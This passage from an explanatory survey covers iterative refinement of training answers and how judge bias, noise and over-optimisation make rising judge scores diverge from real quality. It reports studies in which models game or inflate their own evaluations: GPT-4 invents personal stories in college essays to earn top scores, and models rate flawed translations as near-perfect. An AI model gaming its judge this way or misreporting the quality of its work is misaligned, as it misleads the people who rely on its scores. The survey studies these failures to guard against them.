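| Debaters, advisor and editor | 38.25 | 4.17 |
| Full method, with judge and up to three rounds | 43.55 | 4.32 |

Just having ChatGPT answer the questions again produced about half of the total gain on AlpacaEval and almost nine-tenths of the gain on MT-Bench. The judge and the further rounds together added 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.15 on MT-Bench. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, but it suggests that much of the benefit of refining a weak dataset comes from having a better model write the answers.

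Advice helped only when the advisor could see the answer. When the advisor saw only the question, the trained model scored 16.38% on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.15% for the editor alone.

The improvements were smaller when the starting data was good. Li and colleagues took 6,000 conversations that another method had already selected for quality, refined them with Mixtral, and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 80.1% to 89.8%, and its MT-Bench score from 7.03 to 7.22.

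Poor answers were also the most likely to change. The random Alpaca examples had the largest share of answers with at least one accepted revision. More answers had two or more accepted revisions when Mixtral filled the five roles than when ChatGPT did. The refined answers were much longer on average, and much of the advice was to add details or explanations. So although the editor rewrites the whole answer, in practice CoEvol often extends it. Since graders tend to prefer longer answers, some of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from length.

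In a check on 50 prompts, human annotators preferred the model trained on refined answers 14 times and the baseline 8 times, with 28 ties. On the same prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on refined answers 12 times and the baseline 5 times, with 33 ties. Both favoured the model trained on refined answers, but a split at least as uneven as the annotators' 14 to 8 would happen by chance nearly 30% of the time.

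### SELF: a minimum score and repeated training

Some methods repeat the training as well as the editing. *SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) first taught a small model to criticise and revise its own answers, using examples written by GPT-4. The model then drafted an answer to each new prompt, wrote feedback and rewrote the draft. After training on the rewrites, it repeated the process with another set of prompts. The paper's three "rounds" are training cycles, and each answer is revised only once.

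SELF keeps a rewrite if it meets a minimum standard. The model must rate its own rewrite at least 7 out of 10 or, for mathematics, judge the answer correct. It never compares the rewrite with the draft, so a rewrite that lowered an answer's quality from 9 to 7 would pass, whereas a reliable judge comparing the two would reject it. But a minimum standard can remove an answer that is still bad after improving, which a comparison can't do.

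On GSM8K, this filter raised the accuracy of the training answers from 30% to 44%, but it also cut the number of answers from 4,000 to 1,800, and the trained model's test accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 27.7%. Over three training cycles, test accuracy rose from 25.4% to 29.6%. These scores come from checking answers rather than from a language model's opinion, so they are stronger evidence than a win rate, but only for short problems with one right answer.

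### EVOLVE: training the refiner on pairs

Repeated refinement can make answers worse if the model hasn't learned to refine. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, had three small open models rewrite their own answers three times with no judge. With one of the prompts, the average reward-model score fell from 7.8 to 5.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.4 to −2.4 for Gemma 2 9B.

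Their method, EVOLVE, uses preference pairs to teach refinement as well as direct answering. Write $\Delta(y\mid y')$ for how far training has shifted the log-probability of writing $y$ when the prompt also contains $y'$ as an answer to improve. The refinement loss on one pair is

$$\ell_{\text{SR}}=\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\,[\Delta(y_w\mid y_l)-\Delta(y_l\mid y_l)]\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\,[\Delta(y_w\mid y_w)-\Delta(y_l\mid y_w)]\Big)^2$$

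The first term trains the model to write the preferred answer when the prompt contains the rejected one. The second trains it to keep a preferred answer that is already in the prompt instead of replacing it with the rejected one. EVOLVE combines this loss with the ordinary DPO loss in a ratio of four to one.

The trained model then writes four versions of an answer to each new prompt. It writes the first directly and each later one by rewriting the one before, with no judge in between. The instructions let it improve the current answer or start over, so a version may keep very little of the previous one. Zeng and colleagues turn the four versions into preference pairs, train on them, and repeat the cycle with more prompts.

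### Turning a chain into pairs

DPO trains on pairs of answers, which a developer can make from a chain in several ways. With four versions, from the original $y_0$ to the last, $y_3$, the developer can pair the first version with the last, pair each version with the next, or use every possible pair. The later version in each pair is the preferred answer.

These options are more similar at the start of training than they look. Every pair initially has the same weight in a DPO update, so each pair pushes its preferred version up by one unit and its rejected version down by one. If all the pairs from a chain are in the same update, the totals are as follows.

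| Pairs used | $y_0$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First against last (1 pair) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Neighbours (3 pairs) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Every pair (6 pairs) | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

When each version is paired with the next, each middle version is preferred once and rejected once. These effects cancel out in the first update, which is therefore the same as with a single pair of first against last. Later updates differ because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. If the model has come to favour $y_3$ over $y_0$ but still favours $y_1$ over $y_2$, the pair of $y_1$ and $y_2$ corrects this, which a pair of only the first and last versions can't do.

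**Pairing the first version with the last** gives the largest difference in quality, so the answer labelled as preferred is usually the better one. In Refine-n-Judge's chains, GPT-4 preferred the first revision to the original 94% of the time and the fourth revision to the original every time. But the pair combines every change, which makes it hard to tell which ones improved the answer (the credit assignment problem). In the summer example, the changes are answering the question, dropping the disclaimer and adding a phrase about nature.

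Pairing **neighbours**, meaning each version with the next, separates these changes. One pair trains the model to answer the question, and the next trains it to drop the disclaimer and add the phrase. These pairs resemble CLAIR's and should give a similarly clear signal, as long as the judge was right. Late pairs are the riskiest because the judge's choices become less consistent as the versions become more alike.

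Using **every pair** draws on the whole ranking and gives the middle versions a weak training signal of their own. It relies on preferences being consistent along the chain, since the judge compared only neighbours and never $y_0$ with $y_2$. It also gives long chains more influence, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length. In the TULU data, the 10% of chains in the longest group would supply at least a third of the pairs.

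All three options leave out the last revision, which the judge rejected. A developer could pair it with the final accepted version. In the summer example, this would be the only pair that teaches the model to omit a needless detail. Every other pair favours the later version, so if accepted revisions mostly add text, the model mostly learns to add text. But the label on this extra pair would be unreliable, because the judge's last verdict is often close to a guess.

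When Zeng and colleagues compared the first and last versions directly, a reward model scored the last version higher in 68% of the pairs in the first training cycle and 63% in the second. Another reward model gave almost the same figures. So about a third of the pairs were probably the wrong way round, which isn't surprising when no judge has approved the steps.

They then ignored the order of the chain and chose pairs by reward-model score. They also chose pairs from independent samples in the same way. The table gives the results after two training cycles, with the models answering without refining.

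| How the pairs were made | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before these cycles | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| Chain, first against last | 28.4 | 24.9 |
| Independent samples, chosen by score | 40.7 | 37.1 |
| Chain, chosen by score | 45.0 | 38.0 |

Choosing by score mattered much more than using a chain. It raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 result for chains by 16.6 points, although those runs also used a different value of $\beta$. When responses were chosen by score, a chain beat independent samples by only 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions also scored by win rate.

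## Why a rising judge score can stop meaning a better answer

Zeng and colleagues got their largest gains by choosing answers according to a reward model's score. That works only while a higher score means a better answer. To see how score and quality come apart, it helps to split the judge's score for an answer $y$ into three parts:

$$s(y)=q(y)+b(y)+\varepsilon$$

- $q(y)$ is quality, the thing the judge is supposed to measure.
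- $b(y)$ is bias, an error the judge repeats every time it scores this answer, such as extra credit for length.
- $\varepsilon$ is noise, an error that changes from one reading to the next and averages out to zero.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) use a similar split in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, but they also separate out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Such an error does no harm in a chain because it can't change which version wins.

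### Noise makes the winner look better than it is

Suppose a judge scores four equally good answers with a noise standard deviation of 1 point. The top score will be about 1.03 points too high on average, because the winner is the answer whose score the noise raised most. This bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse, grows to about 1.77 points with 16 answers.

If the answers do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and noise are independent and normally distributed:

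$$\text{expected lead in quality}=\text{lead in score}\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

When quality and noise vary equally, half of an answer's lead in score reflects better quality, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1 point better than the average answer. A higher score still means higher expected quality.

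Noise can do more damage in a chain of revisions, because most revisions of an already good answer may make it worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which a revision lowers quality by 1 point and the judge's comparison of the two versions has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge accepts the revision about 16% of the time, and when it does, the revision appears on average to improve the answer by 0.53 points. If accepted revisions were logged, every entry would be recorded as a gain even as quality fell.

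Hu and Tang also ran loops of this kind. Small Qwen models rewrote the instruction for a task, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The acceptance rule was the same as in a refinement chain, although the models rewrote instructions rather than answers and the noise came from the small number of questions. The first rewrite often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. By the end, the loop's own score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

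A version can also survive because the judge happened to score it too high. If the pipeline stores that score, every later version has to beat it, and a better one may be rejected. Hu and Tang's results fit this explanation, though they didn't isolate the cause. A judge that compares both versions afresh each round avoids the problem.

Repeated readings reduce noise. The average of four independent readings has half the standard deviation of one. It has exactly the same bias.

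### Bias moves the answer towards what the judge overrates

The next example leaves out noise. Over five rounds, the refiner improves an answer a lot at first, then a little, and then starts to damage it. Each round also adds something the judge overrates, worth 0.4 points in the judge's score. The totals are relative to the original answer.

| Round | Change in quality | Change in bias | Change in score | Total quality | Total score |
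|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | **1.6** | 2.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1.4 | **3.0** |
| 5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | **3.0** |

Quality peaks at 1.6 after round 3, but the judge's score keeps rising until it reaches its maximum of 3.0 after round 4. A judge that accepts only higher scores returns the version from round 4, which is better than the original but worse than the version from round 3. If the rule also accepts ties, as Refine-n-Judge's prompt sometimes does, the chain accepts the version from round 5 and ends with quality at 1.0, no better than after the first round.

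The judge accepts a harmful revision whenever the revision gains more score from the judge's bias than it loses from lower quality. This is most likely late in a chain of revisions, when little real improvement is left. The needless sentence about summer fruit in the watermelon answer could be accepted for this reason.

If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each comparison in this example, the judge accepts the harmful revision in round 4 about 66% of the time. Averaging four readings raises that to 79%, because averaging reduces the noise but not the judge's bias towards the harmful revision.

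The bias grows steadily in the table, but it doesn't have to. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better. It learns to score longer answers higher, which is harmless for ordinary answers. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data. The extra length no longer makes them better, but the reward model still scores them higher for it. A judge can therefore be accurate on the original answers but badly biased on the tenth revision.

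### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this effect systematically, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the measure of quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to act as judges. Finally, they tracked quality while optimising against each judge with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, neither of which revises an answer.

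To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of the log-probability shift $\Delta(y)$ from the DPO formula, taken over the answers that the optimised model gives. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 samples, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For 1,000 samples it gives about 5.9, so 62 times as many samples produce only about three times the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that the formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is lower when the model often produces the same answer, because choosing among identical answers changes nothing.

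Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gain in quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the gain in quality is 0.99 with 16 samples and peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400. It falls to 1.16 with 60,000 samples, even though the judge's score for the chosen answer keeps rising.

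The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to 1,000 samples, still fit when tested with up to 60,000. Larger judges and more training labels both improved answer quality and reduced over-optimisation. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimising a larger model improved its answers less, since they were better to begin with, but led to about the same amount of over-optimisation.

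Answer quality can rise and then fall under DPO, even though DPO has no separate judge to over-optimise against. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing this pattern in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. So refined answers can carry a judge's bias into the training data, and training on them can over-optimise again.

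*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why optimising harder against a judge amplifies the judge's bias. In theory, the best model for a given judge multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An answer that the judge overrates by 1 point therefore becomes $e^{1/\lambda}$ times too likely relative to a fairly rated one. Weakening the penalty from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0.25$ raises that factor from about 2.7 to about 55.

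### What more comparison data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed, the gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

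The smaller of $K$ and $\ln M$ sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, allowing more optimisation helps. If $\ln M$ is smaller, the judge has too little information to guide further optimisation, and extra divergence risks lowering quality.

They derived this from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution, then tested it on real models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the labels and measured quality. The judges had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average quality at any n.

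For the smallest judge, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, while lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained only 80% and 57%. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ was clearer for the larger judges. When the researchers added noise to the labels, so that about a third were wrong, $\ln M$ fit marginally better for the smallest judge. The data are strong evidence that peak quality grows very slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence that the square root belongs in the formula.

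On the fitted curve, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% of the gain from increasing it from 600 to 300,000. Even 30 million comparisons would add less than 60% of that gain. More data also makes it safe to optimise somewhat harder, because the divergence worth allowing grows with $\ln M$. The divergence of best-of-n grows with $\ln n$, so ten times the data supports up to about ten times as many samples.

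Aouad and colleagues approximated the result of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already sampled, without training a model, and found the same pattern. As in the 2022 study, they measured quality with another model's score, so neither set of curves shows errors that both models share.

### Why the curves apply to refinement only by analogy

It is tempting to put the number of rounds on the horizontal axis and expect the same curve. The mathematics doesn't support that.

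The best-of-n formula assumes that every candidate is an independent draw from the original model, but a revised answer is based on the previous version and often on a list of its faults. The refiner may also be a different, stronger model. It can write an answer that the original model would almost never produce, even in thousands of attempts. Five rounds of revision are therefore not equivalent to best-of-5, and could move the answer much further from the original model's usual output.

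The number of rounds doesn't measure divergence either, because one round might replace a single word and the next might rewrite everything. In principle, a developer could estimate how far a chain's final answers are from the original model's distribution, but this would require the probability of reaching each answer through every possible series of revisions.

Even a good estimate of divergence wouldn't show where the peak is. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and they warn against using divergence to compare methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar gap in the judge's own score. At each level of divergence, best-of-n came close to the highest possible score, while reinforcement learning and DPO fell well short. There is no reason to expect refinement to match either curve.

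Afrin and Shihab's theory comes closer to covering chains. They prove a limit on the quality a search can lose to judge error when it picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, and this limit grows only with $\sqrt{\ln K}$. The limit still holds when each candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the judge's errors remain as well behaved as they were before the search began. Refinement guided by the judge's criticism is likely to violate that condition, because each revision is written to score well with the judge.

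Gao and colleagues also plotted quality against the judge's score instead of divergence, and best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. This comparison transfers more easily to a refinement chain, where a developer can plot a held-out judge's score against the judge's score. If the held-out score levels off or falls while the judge's score climbs, the chain is probably over-optimising.

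### Several judges instead of one

If different judges have different biases, averaging their scores should cancel some of the error. Suppose half of the bias in the five-round example is specific to each judge and cancels out, leaving 0.2 points per round. The average score then changes by +1.2, +0.7, +0.3, 0.0 and −0.2. Round 4 is rejected because it doesn't raise the score, so the chain ends at the best version.

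Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found strong support for this idea. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as the measure of quality. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the lowest score, so that one sceptical judge is enough to hold an answer back;
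- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar r-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(r)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, there was no over-optimisation when the judges' scores were combined by taking the lowest or by penalising disagreement. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. All three methods beat a single judge, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the starting model.

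Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human preferences and compared an ensemble whose five members shared the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, with one whose members were each pretrained separately. With best-of-n on a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by a single judge beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining.

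But even the more varied ensemble had biases that all or most of its members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the judges rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers. Averaging doesn't help when the members are wrong in the same direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result approaches what the developer would get by optimising the members' average judgement, including any bias in it.

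A standard formula shows how quickly overlap uses up the benefit. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine large models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The best single judge roughly matched the panel's majority vote on one dataset and clearly beat it on two others. A test on preference pairs gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective judges.

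Better or more varied models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

How a developer combines the judges also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of judges to train a small model to answer medical questions. When they took a plain average of the scores from one pair, the model scored 0.307 on the test, between the 0.296 and 0.338 it scored when trained with each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the most disagreement between the judges raised the test score to 0.347. With a different pair, and more weight on the more confident judge, the model scored 0.364.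 On science questions, the advantage of combining judges over using the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

Liu and colleagues note that discarding disagreements sometimes throws away a correct judgment, when one judge has spotted a problem that the other missed. This filtering also can't remove an answer that both judges overrate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared bias. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8. They may all be right, or the answer may deserve 6 and all five may overrate it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, with no disagreement between judges, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence of quality.

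A held-out judge can provide that evidence only if its errors are unrelated to those of the other judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the judges was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, where developers cannot check answers exactly and most need human ratings.

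## What human raters found when answers were refined repeatedly

Studies of refinement rarely have people rate every version of an answer. Two that did found that repeated refinement could make answers worse. In one, a model rewrote student essays using a judge's feedback, and the judge's scores kept rising after people's scores had stalled. In the other, a model repeatedly expanded its advice to rice farmers with no judge involved.

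### An essay experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model acted as the judge, which wrote feedback on each essay and scored it, and as the author, which rewrote the essay in response. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the results may not carry over to current models.

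Each rewrite in the loop replaced the previous version whatever its score. The prompts also told the judge to suggest improvements even when an essay was good, and told the author to edit the essay instead of copying it. Forced editing may therefore explain some of any decline in quality.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and three of them rated each essay. No rater saw two essays from the same series, so nobody could reward a version for being newer. A separate copy of the model also scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores did not affect the rewriting. People and models used the same rubric, with scores from 1 to 10 for style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation), plus an overall score.

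With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from the copy of the judge outside the loop stayed close to the human scores. With GPT-4, the judge in the loop also scored the middle versions higher than people did, but the human scores were rising again by the end. The paper graphs these results without giving exact averages.

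The GPT-3.5 results also varied by rubric criterion. For conventions, human and judge scores both kept rising. For style, depth and detail, the human scores levelled off after the first round or dropped in the last few rounds. This is plausible, since a model can keep correcting grammar by following fairly clear rules but has no such rules for adding depth.

The paper prints one full series from each model. GPT-3.5's essay was about leading a school choral speaking team. The first two rounds reworded much of the text and added two sentences about leadership at the end. In round 3 the author returned the essay unchanged, yet the judge's score for detail fell from 9 to 7. The last two rounds mostly added more sentences about leadership, although the author was free to rewrite the whole essay.

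GPT-4's essay was about happiness and contained no personal stories. The judge asked for some, and the author added a lonely semester at college and then a cheerful friend called Lisa. The judge then gave the essay 10 on every criterion. In a real college application, invented experiences would be a serious problem. The rubric's description of the best style includes "honest" writing, but no criterion covers whether the events in an essay happened.

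### When the author and the judge share a history

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier exchange the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

| | Judge sees one round | Judge sees three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Author sees one round** | Clear gap between judge and people | No significant gap |
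| **Author sees three rounds** | No significant gap | Clear gap, and the larger of the two |

With GPT-3.5, the judge overrated the essays when both roles had the same history, and more so when that history was longer. Pan and colleagues suggest that the instructions separating the two roles make up a smaller share of the text as the shared history grows. The author and the judge then start to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly approves.

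The ratings from the copy outside the loop support part of this explanation. If GPT-3.5 simply overrated its own writing, that copy should have overrated the essays too. However, it is odd that such a small mismatch should matter so much, since an author given one round and a judge given three still have the most recent round in common. Each combination also had only 23 series, so a gap may exist even where it wasn't statistically significant.

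A simpler possibility is that a judge scores a revision higher because it is presented as a revision. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing market research reports, raises this concern about its own reviewer, whose scores reached a perfect 10 within four rounds. But when another model compared versions without being told their order, it still preferred the later ones, which this bias can't explain. Without human ratings, though, it isn't clear that the later reports were better.

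A test on a newer model gives only partial support for separating the roles. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review* (not the Song who surveyed preference data), planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The measure was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to distinguish the two. The experiment tests Pan and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, because it measured error detection rather than inflated scores.

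### Inflated scores without a long history

Scores can also inflate when the model sees very little history. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models refine their own translations for ten rounds, seeing only the previous round each time. A rewrite replaced the old version only if the model's own feedback scored it higher, which makes this loop closer to Refine-n-Judge than the essay experiment was. Because the rule accepts only higher-scoring versions, a rising score is weak evidence that the translations improved.

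A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations for each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum of −25.

| Model | Its own score, before → after | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 |
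| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 |

All three models eventually rated their translations as almost perfect, while the human scores barely moved or got slightly worse. In one example, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two rounds it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but kept the mistakes. The score it gave itself rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

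The bottleneck for this sentence was finding the errors, since GPT-4 could fix them once it knew where they were. A separate feedback model, which had access to the correct translation, marked the errors without giving the corrections. After two rounds with this feedback, the human score had risen from −11 to −1.

These human ratings come from one person and cover only the first and last versions, so they can't show whether quality peaked in between. An automatic comparison with reference translations found no improvement in the intermediate versions for GPT-4 or Gemini. Shared history therefore can't be the only cause of inflated scores. An acceptance rule based on the model's own ratings can also inflate scores by keeping the versions that the model overrates.

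### Ten rounds of advice for rice farmers

The second study in which people rated every version is *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026). It used data from 28 rice fields on a farm in Fukushima, Japan. A statistical model predicted each field's yield, and a chart showed how much factors such as temperature and soil carbon raised or lowered the predictions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used the chart to write advice for farmers.

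In each of ten further rounds, Claude wrote code for more charts and then rewrote all of its advice using the results. The prompt asked it to include both the new and the original information, which gave it little reason to cut anything. By the last round it had produced 93 charts. No judge scored or criticised the advice during these rounds, and each version replaced the one before.

Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 language models from five developers then rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. The versions appeared in random order, with no indication of which round each came from.

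| Raters | Original | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

Refinement first raised the average score from the crop scientists by 33% and from the models by 30%. Further refinement made the answers worse, and the crop scientists rated the last version 28% below the original. Curves fitted to the scores peaked slightly earlier than the scores themselves, at round 2.5 for the crop scientists and round 3.5 for the models.

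The early gains came largely from more specific advice. For managing temperature early in the season, the original answer recommended shallow flooding in hot periods but gave no numbers. The round 3 version gave a water depth of 3 to 5 centimetres for cool periods and recommended windbreaks or covers if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. This passage grew from 37 words to 70. The crop scientists' ratings for specificity rose by 2.17 points from the original to their peak, more than for any other criterion.

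The crop scientists' ratings rose and then fell on five of the seven criteria: specificity, clarity, practicality, relevance to the local context, and scientific credibility. Their ratings for conciseness trended downward overall, from a high of 4.83 in rounds 1 and 3 to 2.33 in round 10.

The crop scientists' scores for considering costs rose instead. They peaked at 4.67 in rounds 7 and 8 and were still 4.50 in round 10. But the farm data contained no economic information, so Claude's calculations of costs and returns were unsupported. The criterion was only whether the advice addressed costs, and the later versions did. Even experts can therefore give high ratings to unsupported content when they are judging only whether a topic is covered.

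### Could the model judges find the peak?

The language models gave higher scores than the crop scientists on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average. The two groups agreed much more on the order of the versions. The table shows this agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups put the versions in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Criterion | Crop scientists' peak round | Models' peak round | Models' overscoring | Rank correlation |
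|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4 | 3 | 2.27 | 0.58 |
| Relevance to context | 3 | 2 and 4 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| Scientific credibility | 3 | 2 and 4 | 2.08 | 0.90 |
| Practicality | 2 and 3 | 4 | 2.06 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| Conciseness | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| Cost consideration | 7 and 8 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.71 |
| Average of all seven | 3 | 4 | 1.80 | 0.76 |

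The models' average score peaked within one round of the crop scientists' on every row. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that model judges can find the best version even though their absolute scores are unreliable. With only 11 versions, though, the correlations are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the average score's correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.94.

They also treat the overscoring as a roughly constant shift, which wouldn't affect the order. But the gap between the models' and the crop scientists' average scores grew from 1.1 points for the original to 2.5 for the last version. As a result, the models rated the last version above the original, while the crop scientists rated it well below. In the earlier score model, this means the judges' bias grew over the rounds, even though the refiner never saw their scores.

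Individual judges varied widely. The best, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the crop scientists' peak on seven of the eight rows. The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, did so on only one, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 had also written the advice, so its result fits the evidence that models overrate their own work, though this is only one model judging one set of texts.

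Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks. Seven of the eight expert peaks fall in or next to round 3, so a judge that always picked round 3 would do just as well. Gemini was also the best of 14 judges on this one set of advice, so its lead may be partly due to chance.

### What the rice study can't show

The rice study is evidence of over-extension, not over-optimisation, because no judge guided the rewriting. Claude kept adding analysis after the advice had become good enough. Cayir and colleagues found a similar late decline when their refiner ran without a judge. GPT-4 preferred the ninth revision to the sixth only 40% of the time.

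The study also followed just one chain. Ratings from twelve experts are a fairly good measure of the quality of these 11 texts, but another run of the same prompts might have peaked at round 1 or round 6. The 23 essays give a better idea of how much chains vary, although their raters were less specialised. Farmers didn't rate the advice, and nobody tested it in a field.

### Evidence from newer models

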